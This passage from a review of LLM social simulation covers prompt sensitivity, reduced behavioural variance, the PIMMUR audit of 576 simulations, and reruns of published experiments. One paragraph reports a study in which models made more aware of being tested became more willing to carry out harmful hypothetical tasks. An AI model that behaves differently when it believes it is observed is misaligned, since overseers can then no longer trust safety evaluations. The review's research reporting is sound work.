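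The best reply is to claim less. Anthis and colleagues consider the method ready only for pilot and exploratory studies, and Larooij and Törnberg take a similar view, suggesting that simulations may be most useful for trying out ideas early in a project. They disagree more about the future. Anthis and colleagues expect the method to have more uses as models improve. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a reason to doubt this. GPT-4 can predict the results of many experiments, but a correct prediction doesn't reveal which social process produced the result, and a government needs to know that if it wants to change the process. Schelling's two boards, for example, looked almost the same although the pieces had different preferences.

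### The rules around the agents

Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that improving the agents would not be enough. Much of what happens in a society depends on what people can see, what they are allowed to do and what they must give up to do it, so a simulation has to specify more than its agents. Li and Tao set out the other parts formally, and the table gives the main ones in plain terms with invented examples.

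| Part | What the researcher has to decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions | Who exists, who knows whom, and what each agent believes | Has every citizen heard of the new tax? |
| Visibility | What each agent sees before it acts | Which posts appear at the top of a feed? |
| Schedule | Which agents act at each step | Does everyone post equally often? |
| Transition | How the agents' actions change their world | How many tax cheats does an inspector catch? |

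Researchers often leave these decisions to the software's defaults or make them in the agents' instructions, where they are hard to notice. Suppose a government wants to know whether more frequent tax inspections would reduce cheating. If the simulation consists of agents talking to each other, the only way to include the policy is to tell them that inspections have become more frequent. The result then shows how a language model reacts to that sentence. Every simulated taxpayer also hears the news, whereas many real ones would find out late or never.

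Li and Tao ran no experiments of their own, but others' results support them. In SovSim, Borah's game with a shared pool of money, the boss and king versions differed only in the limit on what the powerful agent could take, yet the pool lasted longer under the boss. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the design of a simulated social network with 100 agents, who chose whom to answer and repost while their opinions stayed fixed. Changing how often agents became active altered how strongly like-minded agents clustered with all four families of language models. Changing the number of recommended posts made little difference. So some design decisions matter far more than others, and researchers would have to test them to find out which.

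One objection is that fixed rules for the environment bring back the rigid models that language models were supposed to improve on. Li and Tao answer that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and software, where they are harder to find. Hybrid simulations, such as Dave and colleagues' market for AI models, make the assumptions visible. Li and Tao also recognise that if the researchers' rules largely determine the result, the agents only add a story to it. Dave and colleagues' market illustrates this danger too.

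### Customers who talk

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, make a more basic objection, which would remain even if language models had no technical flaws. They start from the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how a new product spreads:

new adopters = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here F is the share of people who already have the product, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of other people. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year. Once half have adopted, the yearly rate is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5, or about 4.3% of all people. When 90% have adopted, the rate falls to about 1.5%, because few people are left to adopt. The total share of adopters follows an S-shaped curve.

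An agent-based version needs one rule. Each year an agent adopts with probability p because of advertising, and has another chance to adopt, with probability q times the share of its neighbours who have adopted. Raising p makes the curve take off earlier, and raising q makes it steeper later, so a researcher can see the separate effects of advertising and neighbours.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the rule with 100 language-model agents. One agent, Novy, loves new technology, and another, Stony, is set in his ways. The first problem is that each step in the Bass model represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes. Either one chat has to stand for a year of changing opinions, or the computer has to generate a year of chats.

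If Novy and Stony get only one conversation a year, it can't be small talk. The researcher therefore tells them to discuss the product and reach a decision within ten rounds, which removes much of the spontaneity that was the reason for using a language model. The researcher could also tell Stony to adopt the product once enough friends have done so, but then the conversation would serve no purpose and the old rule would be enough.

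Stony's character is also hard to simulate. He should resist a new product for years and then perhaps accept it as the world changes. If the instructions are too strict about his role, he will never change his mind, but if they are too loose, he may accept the product as soon as Novy reminds him of a successful demonstration that he never saw.

The simulation produces thousands of conversations and a curve. If the curve is too steep, the researcher has to rewrite personas or change the memory system and try again without knowing which change will help, because there is no single parameter to lower, like q in the Bass model. Zeng and colleagues compare the result to the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. Such agents are too complicated to explain a social pattern as the Bass model does, and still too unlike people to forecast one reliably.

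This is a thought experiment, and nobody built the model. The argument's strength also depends on the agents conversing. The sentence that Liu and colleagues add to every agent's description works somewhat like p or q, except that its effect depends partly on its wording. Zeng and colleagues still recommend language-model agents where the conversation itself is the subject, as in mock trials, practice negotiations and the training of doctors, and where a person's role stays stable.

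### When wording changes the result

Whether a language model follows an instruction as its author meant it is something researchers can measure. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did so by giving models a task with a known answer. They used the Hegselmann–Krause model of opinion, in which people ignore views too far from their own:

new opinion = average opinion of the neighbours who are within a distance ε of one's own

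Opinions run from −1 to 1. If ε is 0.9, a person at 0.2 whose neighbours are at 0.1, 0.4 and −0.9 ignores the one at −0.9 and moves to 0.25.

The language-model version had 20 agents, each with a numerical opinion on free markets and planned economies. A program turned each number into words, such as "slightly in favor of", and the model wrote a post. Each agent then read the posts of its neighbours within the allowed distance and wrote an updated opinion, which another prompt turned back into a number. Ju and colleagues counted how often an agent ended up on the wrong side of the question.

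The three versions of the experiment differed only in the last prompt. The original asked whether the opinion was on side 1 and told the model to choose −1 otherwise. A reworded version asked whether it was 1 or −1. A third asked for a score from −5 to 5 without first asking for the side. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 2 in networks where more or fewer of the agents were connected.

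| Chance that two agents are connected | Original prompt | Reworded | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.7% wrong | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 23.2% | 48.4% |
| 100% | 11.8% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

The rewording raised errors in every network, though the jump to 44% was by far the largest, and the results varied widely around these averages. The instructions for forming an opinion had not changed, so the increase came from the step that measures opinions. A researcher using the simulation would still get wrong numbers. In another test, Ju and colleagues removed the line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts. With Llama 3, the average distance from the correct opinion fell from 2.1 to 1.2 points on the eleven-point scale. Nobody could have known that this change helped without the correct answers, which aren't available in a simulation of a real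 society.

The problem also appears in models newer than Llama 2 and 3. Ye and colleagues tested for it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with the same strategic persona, written either plainly or as a fuller description. With GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Across three formats, the largest difference in cooperation was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Changing how the program presented the game's history had much less effect, and clearly changed cooperation only in GPT-5.2.

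A researcher who had tried only the plain version with GPT-5.2 would have reported a society of cooperators. This is a problem even for exploratory work, because researchers would form different hypotheses depending on how they formatted a paragraph.

Researchers can test for such effects before they draw conclusions. Ye and colleagues propose an audit in which the researcher states a claim, varies the choices that shouldn't matter to it, and reports on a standard card whether the claim still holds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) distinguishes a result that changes with a relevant feature of the situation, which shows where the claim holds, from one that changes with the layout of a persona, which makes the claim partly about the software. A result that passes an audit may still be false, because a model may be wrong in the same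 way under every wording.

### Language models against the rules they replace

In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer to the critics by comparing language models with conventional rules. They began with ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's. In each, a language model received the same information as the rule and chose from the same actions. They scored every run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of ten rule-based runs, with 1 as a perfect match.

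The rule-based runs scored 0.911, and only chance kept them from scoring higher. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885. The models did worst relative to the rule-based runs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament where players had to follow fixed strategies exactly.

These scores show that opaque and partly random agents can behave predictably when their task is narrow. They don't show that the agents behave like people, because they compare the agents with another model. The language models' training data probably also included descriptions of Schelling's model and many of the others. And a researcher who gets the same outcome from a one-line rule has little reason to use a language model. The language models did add something when the agents in Schelling's model were given a fuller description that included moving costs and patience. The neighbourhood became just as segregated,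 but took 18 steps instead of 12.

A second test used real events. Zhang and colleagues report another team's hybrid simulation of how 1,000 Twitter users' attitudes changed during the MeToo, abortion-rights and Black Lives Matter movements. Language models played the 300 most influential users, and simple rules updated the other 700. The team tried five rules for each movement, and in all 15 cases adding the language models made the simulated attitudes follow the real ones more closely.

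| Movement | Best correlation with rules alone | Best correlation with the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 0.483 | 0.724 |
| Abortion rights | 0.733 | 0.758 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.448 | 0.605 |

This is good evidence for hybrids, but the choice of rule still mattered a lot. For abortion rights, the hybrid with the rule that worked best for the other two movements reached only 0.427, well below the best rule alone. The simulated influencers matched their real counterparts' stance at least 90% of the time but scored poorly on a measure that gives more weight to rare answers, which suggests that they mostly repeated the majority view. The movements were also widely covered in the press, so the models' training data may have included accounts of how opinion developed.

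The third test used census data from Chicago to study residential segregation, Schelling's subject. Zhang and colleagues started from the city as it was in 2010, moved 15% of households at random, and ran the simulation for 15 steps to see whether the original pattern of segregation returned. They measured segregation by the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for two groups to be spread evenly.

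| What determined the moves | Black–White index at the end |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.05 |
| Schelling's rule, random destination | 0.743 |
| Language model | 0.782 |
| Schelling's rule, best destination | 0.788 |
| Rule that weighs the same factors as the language model | 0.839 |
| Separate threshold for each group | 0.875 |
| *Actual figure in 2010* | *0.835* |

The index was 0.716 after the random moves, so the language model recovered a little over half of the lost segregation. One of the rules came much closer to the census figure, but it produced too much segregation between Asian and White residents. The language model ended at 0.435 on the Asian–White index, against 0.434 in the census. It was the only version that moved towards the census on the Black–White and Hispanic–White indices and also stayed close on the Asian–White one.

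Matching several patterns at once is a harder test than matching one, because a wrong model is less likely to pass it by luck. Agent-based modellers call this pattern-oriented modelling, and *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) lists it among their established methods. But the language-model version's match depended partly on hand-written limits on moving. Without them, it also produced too much segregation. One of these limits capped how far households could gather among their own race. Zhang and colleagues mention the other limits when describing the rule-based versions, but not this one. The rule-based versions may have produced too much segregation partly because they had no similar cap.

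The simulations' success at forecasting economic indices may come partly from information they already had. Simulated American households answered survey questions about their finances for each month from January 2020 to March 2026, and the resulting index had a correlation of 0.96 with official consumer confidence, better than twelve statistical methods. But the forecast includes a share of the previous month's official figure, and all 75 months fall before the language model's knowledge cutoff, so the model may have read about them. A test on the three months after the cutoff avoids this second problem, but three months are too few to establish much.

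### What shared standards would require

Each of these tests used different data and a different measure of success, so nobody can say whether SocioVerse2 is more accurate than AgentSociety or OASIS. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, another ICML position paper from 2026, calls on the field to pause its expansion and agree on how to check its work. It warns that officials could use untested simulations to make serious decisions in areas such as epidemics and public policy.

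Under the proposal, researchers would test their simulations on shared benchmarks, each built around a specific problem, publish the data, and follow repeatable evaluation procedures that draw on methods from social science and the study of complex systems. The choice of measure would matter as much as sharing the benchmarks and data. Most of the 21 studies covered by *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) checked whether agents matched the human average, and fewer checked whether they varied as much as people do. A benchmark that scored only averages would make it standard practice to overlook variation.

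Agreement on common frameworks may be hard to reach. Agent-based modellers proposed such frameworks long before language models, but Larooij and Törnberg report that few people adopted them. The field is also growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone.

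## Whether simulated populations vary as real ones do

Behavioural variance is how widely the members of a population differ in what they do. Most tests of simulated people compare averages, which can match even if the agents are far more alike than the people they represent. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviews 21 studies, 14 of which compared their agents with people. All 14 checked the average, and nine also checked the spread. Most of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do, and none claimed that they varied as much.

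### The right average with the wrong spread

In a well-known guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The table shows invented guesses from two groups of five, with spread measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the group's average.

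| Group | Guesses | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5, 20, 33, 42, 65 | 33 | 20.3 |
| Agents | 33, 33, 33, 33, 33 | 33 | 0 |

The two groups have the same average and the same target, 22, but the person who guessed 20 wins, while the agents all tie. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this difference.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* shows a milder version of this with real data. GPT-4's guesses and people's guesses both peaked at 33, 50 and 66. These are natural places to stop, since 50 is the middle of the range, 33 is two-thirds of 50, and 66 is about two-thirds of 100. People also made many guesses between these numbers, but GPT-4 seldom did.

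According to the paper, a simulation with the right average but too little spread can still support claims about the general pattern, such as that guesses cluster around 33. It can't reliably show exactly how many players guess 33 or why a particular agent chose its number. If the average is also wrong, even the general pattern may not apply to people.

Some questions need little variation among agents. Schelling's board became segregated even when all the pieces followed the same rule. Studies of tipping points or polarisation usually need much more variation. The paper puts nine of the 21 studies in this category, and only four of the nine checked both the average and the spread.

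### When the spread decides the outcome

A classic model of riots shows how much can depend on variation. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

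If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. If all 100 people had a threshold of 50, nobody would riot, because nobody would go first. Agents that all give the typical person's answer would form a crowd like this.

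Granovetter also considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve, which is more realistic. The riot grows according to

share rioting at the next step = share of people whose threshold is at or below the share rioting now

The table applies this formula to crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25.

| Standard deviation of the thresholds | People who end up rioting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
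| 12 | about 4 |
| 13 | nearly 100 |
| 50 | about 90 |

The jump in rioting comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2. If a real crowd had a standard deviation of 13 and the simulated crowd had only 5, the real crowd would riot and the simulated one would stay quiet. So a simulation with too little variation can get even the general pattern wrong. The direction of the error is also hard to guess, since a simulated crowd with a standard deviation of 13 would riot slightly more than a real one with 50.

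People don't apply their thresholds as exactly as this model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, therefore gave each person a probability of rioting:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(m × (threshold − percentage rioting now)))

A smaller m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. The person with threshold 2 then has a 45% chance of joining a single rioter, so the lack of anyone with threshold 1 no longer reliably stops the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the outcome's sensitivity to one person's threshold. It could also start riots in groups with too few instigators, especially large groups.

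Randomness is much less likely to start a riot when everyone is alike. In the crowd where all thresholds are 50, the same formula gives each person about a 1 in 22,000 chance of starting one at any step. Language-model agents may also lack this randomness, since *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reports that they often fail to reproduce people's erratic choices and mistakes.

### How much variation is missing

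Estimates of how much less agents vary than people differ widely. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) reports that agents' responses were 20 to 300 times less variable than people's, although its simulations reproduced several group-level patterns.

Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a figure of one-twentieth in *From Blueprint to Reality*. They simulated older people in China deciding whether to use a digital care service that monitors their health and detects falls. Twenty agents and 20 real people aged 60 or over answered yes or no in eight situations, which varied in whether neighbours knew one another, whether a trusted health centre recommended the service, and whether neighbours had a tradition of helping each other. Across the eight situations, the share of agents who said yes correlated at 0.974 with the share of people who did.

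The one-twentieth figure can't describe these answers. For a yes-or-no question,

variance = p × (1 − p)

where p is the share who say yes, so the average determines the spread. If half the people say yes, the variance is 0.25. A twentieth of that is 0.0125, which would require about 99% of the agents to give the same answer. Their average would then be far from the people's, whereas Ling and colleagues found the averages close together. They show no calculation for the figure, so it adds little to the other evidence.

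In a supply-chain game, firms order goods from one another, and small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of agents reproduced the effect, but their orders varied much less than people's. Sharing information made orders steadier in all four kinds of agent team, while studies of people have had mixed results. The paper suggests that steadier agents may make the effects of a change easier to detect. They could also make a manager too confident that sharing information will work.

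*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) also found that agents reproduced a human group's overall level of cooperation, in a repeated game where people on a network choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. But individual people varied widely in how often they cooperated, and the agents often varied less or had a differently shaped distribution. The agents also responded differently to their neighbours' choices than people did. A correct group total is therefore weak evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

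One much larger simulation might seem to show agents becoming more alike as their number grows. Guan and colleagues, who simulated a billion agents, report that individual variability diminishes in larger populations. They mean that random differences between agents cancel out in the average:

uncertainty of the average = standard deviation / √(number of agents)

If the amounts that agents send in a trust game have a standard deviation of $2, the average is uncertain by about 20 cents with 100 agents and 0.2 cents with a million, but the standard deviation is $2 in both cases.

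In another of their experiments, views did converge after 150 agents talked freely for seven simulated days about whether people could build a city on Mars within 50 years. The diversity of the agents' views, measured by how far apart their statements were in meaning, fell by 36%. Within each of the two original camps, though, the agents' reasoning became more varied. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have converged as much.

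### Flattened groups

A population's variance consists of differences within groups and differences between them. A simulation can lose the differences within groups while keeping or exaggerating those between them, so that every member of a group resembles its stereotype.

Suppose two parties have average positions of 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. If positions within each party have a standard deviation of 20, about 31% of the first party's members are on the other party's side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 5, only about 2% are. A simulated society with the smaller standard deviation would look polarised before its agents had spoken, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of their conversations.

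Survey data provide some evidence of this problem. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* describes work by Bisbee and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT's answers with those in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The averages were similar, but ChatGPT's answers varied much less. The simulated data also gave different estimates of how people's characteristics relate to their opinions, and sometimes reversed the conclusion.

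Ling and colleagues found larger differences between social classes among agents than among people. When a trusted source recommended the care service, 17% of the poorest, least educated agents switched from no to yes, compared with 33% of similar people. Among the richest and best educated, 83% of agents and 67% of people switched. But each of these groups had only six members, so each gap between agents and people amounts to one individual.

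### Why the agents are alike

The simplest explanation is that the same model generates every agent's answers. Two real pharmacists of the same age have different families, friends and pasts, while two agents with the same short description differ only through the random sampling used to generate their answers.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* also blames training on text prediction, which it argues rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of people in some situation say A and 30% say B. The usual training score, the average of −log(p), is best when the model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, so a model that learned this perfectly would keep the minority answer.

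The model is more likely to lose this variation in preference training, a later stage in which people or other models compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the preferred ones. If 70% of the raters prefer A, the model scores best by always answering A. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model from its starting point, so some variation survives. The training can also shift the average answer. According to the same paper, models trained on human feedback tend to express more liberal and more polarised views, and role-play does little to correct this.

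Researchers' own settings can remove still more. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 / temperature)

A temperature of 1 leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged. Ling and colleagues used 0.7, which turns an 80–20 split between two words into about 88–12. Borah ran most of the models in the shared-pool game at a setting that made each model's answers nearly identical from run to run.

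Shortcuts for large simulations can have the same effect. Most of the small networks that Guan and colleagues trained to imitate a language model always give the same output for the same input. If the language model would change an agent's opinion in 30% of encounters of a given kind, a network that always picks the most likely outcome would never change it, even though it would be right 70% of the time. On the statement about AI and mass unemployment, the five networks' overall rates of opinion change differed from the language model's by 8.6 to 19.4 percentage points.

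### What the remedies achieve

The most obvious way to restore variation is to tell the model more about each person. Long interviews made Park and colleagues' agents more accurate on surveys but not in economic games. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins gained little from a long record of earlier answers. More detail seems to restore some differences in what people say about themselves, but there is less evidence that it restores differences in how they act.

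Agents given varied descriptions don't necessarily behave in varied ways. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* cites an evacuation simulation in which different personas produced differences between groups, but individual agents still took surprisingly similar routes.

Raising the temperature or adding random agents increases the spread, but may not reproduce lasting differences between individuals. Suppose half of one population always cooperates and the other half never does, while in a second population everyone tosses a coin each round. About 50% cooperate in both, but after 20 rounds the individual cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points in the first population and about 11 in the second. The first also has reliable cooperators who can find one another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* tested populations that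 mixed language-model agents with random ones and still concluded that a faithful simulation may have to represent people's differences explicitly.

Mixing several language models helps only if the models differ in the ways people do. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) tested 540 agents in a game about taking from a shared resource. It classed 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the agents using Amazon's Nova models as the same cooperative type. None were free riders, who take as much as they can and rely on others to hold back. An equal mixture of the three would still be about 96% one type. In Guan and colleagues' trust games, by contrast, the average amount sent differed between models. Mixing those models would add variation, but an agent's generosity would depend partly on which company had built its model.

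Fine-tuning on human answers has better support. On new studies, Kolluri and colleagues' best model matched the distribution of people's answers more closely than the model they started from. This measure depends on the spread of answers as well as the average. But the test used survey answers given separately, and small errors could grow once agents respond to one another.

Researchers can also specify the variation themselves instead of relying on language models for it. Dave and colleagues did this in their market for AI models, where consumers vary but follow fixed rules. *Generative Agents in Agent-Based Modeling* (Adornetto et al., 2025) recommends combining language-model agents with conventional ones and validating the result systematically. With rules, a researcher can set the amount of variation directly from a survey or an experiment, but someone still has to measure it, and the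 agents lose the flexibility that made language models attractive.

### When the agents represent AI systems

Uniform behavior among simulated agents may be accurate if the agents represent AI systems. Two customer-service agents that run on the same model have the same parameters, and many companies are likely to build their agents on the same few models. Giving such agents a human range of temperaments would make the simulation less realistic.

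*Same Method, Different Task* offers the most direct support, since its agents behaved alike even across models from three developers. For 141 of the agents that could go bankrupt, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent and would have hurt nobody else, yet none of them took the maximum. The paper suggests that the agents may have followed the cooperative story in their instructions instead of the actual payoffs. If deployed agents did the same, they could all make the same mistake at once.

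Shared mistakes matter because they change how harm is distributed over time. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of mishandling its work on a given day, so that one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, there will almost never be more than five in a day. If the agents share a fault that the same event triggers, all 100 fail together on about one day in 100 and work properly on the rest. A simulation that made the agents artificially different would miss the days when they all fail together.

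But these were experimental agents, and the researchers did not vary the agents' personas, so the result can't show how alike agents with different jobs would be. Other experiments suggest that instructions and circumstances matter a great deal. Rewording a persona made copies of GPT-5.2 far less cooperative in Ye and colleagues' test, and Gemini agents with different roles behaved very differently in Emergence World's mixed town. The choice of model can matter as much. When playing king in Borah's game, GPT-4o usually preserved the shared pool, while most other models exhausted it.

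Deployed agents differ in their tools, memories, users and model versions. To simulate them, researchers would need to know which models are in use, in what proportions and with what instructions. Agents that share a model are more likely to respond alike to the same input, but companies may give them very different inputs.

A simulation that includes both citizens and AI assistants needs more variation among the citizens than among the assistants. If one language model plays everyone from short descriptions, the assistants may be about as uniform as real ones, while the citizens are probably too much alike. Adding the same random variation to all of them would make the citizens more realistic but could hide the assistants' shared faults.

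## Whether group behaviour comes from interaction or from the model and its instructions

Researchers call a group pattern emergent when it arises from individuals reacting to one another without anyone coordinating the group, as segregation clearly does in Schelling's checkerboard model. Agents that run on the same model may give similar answers before they interact. If 100 of them agree after talking for a simulated week, the conversations may have contributed little to the agreement.

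With language-model agents, the same pattern could appear in three other ways:

- The instructions contain it. Agents told to distrust opposing views will do so whether or not they interact.
- The model works out what the experiment is testing, an ability known as hypothesis awareness, and acts as the researchers seem to expect.
- The model learned the result in training and reproduces it without recognising any experiment, as may have happened with the white families who left Liu and colleagues' simulated block.

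Researchers can test for steering by deleting the sentence in the prompt that might cause it. The other two explanations are harder to rule out because researchers can't delete what a model learned in training.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is the largest attempt to measure how common these problems are. It covers 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The name stands for six criteria, which the team drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

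| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents have only a name and a number of friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what other agents do | The prompt says that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | Agents rephrase a message and retain nothing | 83.5% |
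| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | Agents must "demonstrate confirmation bias" | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't tell what the study is about | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from people | The only comparison is with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

The team found that 91.1% of the studies failed at least one of the six criteria, while 14 studies (2.4%) met all six. The rest had no known failure but did not report some details, such as part of their prompts.

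Most failures concern the last three criteria. If these were independent of one another, the share of studies that met all three would be

0.467 × 0.377 × 0.361 ≈ 0.06

so those three alone could account for the headline figure. Language models made the judgements on two of them.

To test whether models were unaware of what each study was examining, the team showed the study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to name the social phenomenon. The models named it correctly in 65.2% of cases. The rate was 95% for bargaining games, which are common in textbooks, and 25% for open-ended societies such as Smallville.

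In the pilot, older models such as GPT-4o recognised the goal in 50.8% of cases, and the team concludes that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot also used different papers. The team could separate the effect of the models from that of the papers by running the older models on the new papers.

To test minimal control, the team had the same six models check each prompt, alongside the study's goal, for anything that steered agents towards that goal. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract describes these prompts as having "pre-determined the outcome", a much stronger claim than saying that a sentence might have pushed agents in one direction. The team tested the effect of deleting such sentences only in the five studies it ran again.

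The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, agreement between a model and the people averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models tended to object to personality traits, which the people accepted as a normal part of describing someone. A study failed if at least three of the six models flagged it, so a tie counted as a failure.

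Other rules were lenient. A study met the profile criterion if its agents had a role or personality, even if all had the same one, so the 85.4% figure is weak evidence of whether the agents varied as people do.

The team says its criteria apply to claims about human society, not to studies of how groups of machines behave. But a study could be included without making any claim about people, and the sample contains work on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Some of the 91.1% may therefore have failed criteria that weren't meant for them.

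### Five simulations run again

The team then reran five published simulations, each in its original form and in a form that followed the criteria.

| Simulation | Main change | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Deleted an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the news at the end | 32.8% |
| Social balance | Hid who liked whom | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
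| Telephone game | Deleted "as accurately as possible" | Message lost its meaning slowly | Lost it faster |
| Herding | Replaced a list of others' answers with a conversation | Agents often switched to the others' answer | Switched less often |
| Network growth | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents collected many friends | About the same |

According to the abstract, the reported effects "often vanish or reverse", but in these figures four effects became weaker, one survived and none reversed. Herding vanished only in some versions of the test.

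The fake-news simulation comes from *From Skepticism to Acceptance* (2024). In the rerun, 30 agents discussed a false story for 20 rounds. Agents given the original instructions repeated the instructions' line about confirmation bias in their reasoning. Without that line, more agents asked for independent verification, and the share of believers fell by about two-fifths. The two statistics reported for this drop can't come from the same test, but either one makes chance an unlikely explanation.

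Cisneros-Velarde's social balance study concerns a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider. Three people are in balance if all of them are friends or if two friends share an enemy. A later version of the theory also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. The original prompt told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of someone would be positive or negative. In the revised version, agents had to infer these relationships from a group conversation.

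When the team made its changes separately, hiding the relationships (which it calls "unawareness") lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points, and giving agents profiles lowered it by 14. But an agent that doesn't know two of its acquaintances are enemies can't take sides between them, whether or not it recognises Heider's theory. The agents' reasoning is better evidence that recognition played a part. In the original version they often cited the theory, whereas in the revised one an agent with two friends who were enemies usually remarked on the conflict and kept both as friends.

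*Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2025) includes a telephone game in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain. Agents without the instruction to be accurate did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (P = 0.079). The paper treats the two groups as alike, but a P value this close to the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence that they are.

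Cho and co-authors first ran the herding test, which used 2,152 multiple-choice questions. An agent's odds of switching its answer were 1.54 times as high when it read a list of the other agents' answers as when it talked to them. For example, if 20% switched after a conversation, about 28% would switch after reading the list.

De Marzo and co-authors originally told each agent joining a network how many friends the existing members had, and the newcomers made popular members more popular. In the revised version, newcomers couldn't see who was popular. They talked to everyone and chose friends by the impression they got. A few agents still collected many friends, so a preference for popular members can't be the only explanation for the pattern.

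These comparisons show what the prompts had contributed, but not that the revised agents are more like people, because the team compared the two versions only with each other and collected no human data. The reruns would fail the team's own realism criterion.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that correctly names an experiment when asked may not have thought of it while taking part. The audit can't show whether the agents did, because the team measured recognition in the newest models but ran its experiments on older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The team also didn't ask the models which result the researchers expected, and an agent would need some idea of that result to aim for it.

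In a 1959 precedent from human research, the psychologist Martin Orne reported that an effect appeared only in volunteers who could state his hypothesis.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more direct test with language models. The researchers edited models internally to raise or suppress their awareness of being tested, then compared their behaviour. Greater awareness made the models more willing to carry out harmful tasks presented as hypothetical, while its effect on tasks with real data varied. These were safety tests of single models, not simulations of a society, but the results make it risky to assume that such awareness is harmless or always makes a model behave better.

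The PIMMUR paper suggests running simulations on models trained only on historical texts, which shouldn't know about experiments devised later. In studies of bargaining or conformity, this would avoid much of the problem of models already knowing the experiment, but such models would be poor stand-ins for social media users.

### Agents that agree on a name

The sharpest dispute about training data concerns an experiment in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). The experiment used the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to pick the same name. The players were 24 agents running on one model, and each name was one of ten letters. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random. Each gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.

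Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions. It described a game between two players and didn't mention a population, so agents had no incentive to make the whole group agree. Even so, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, and those running on Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

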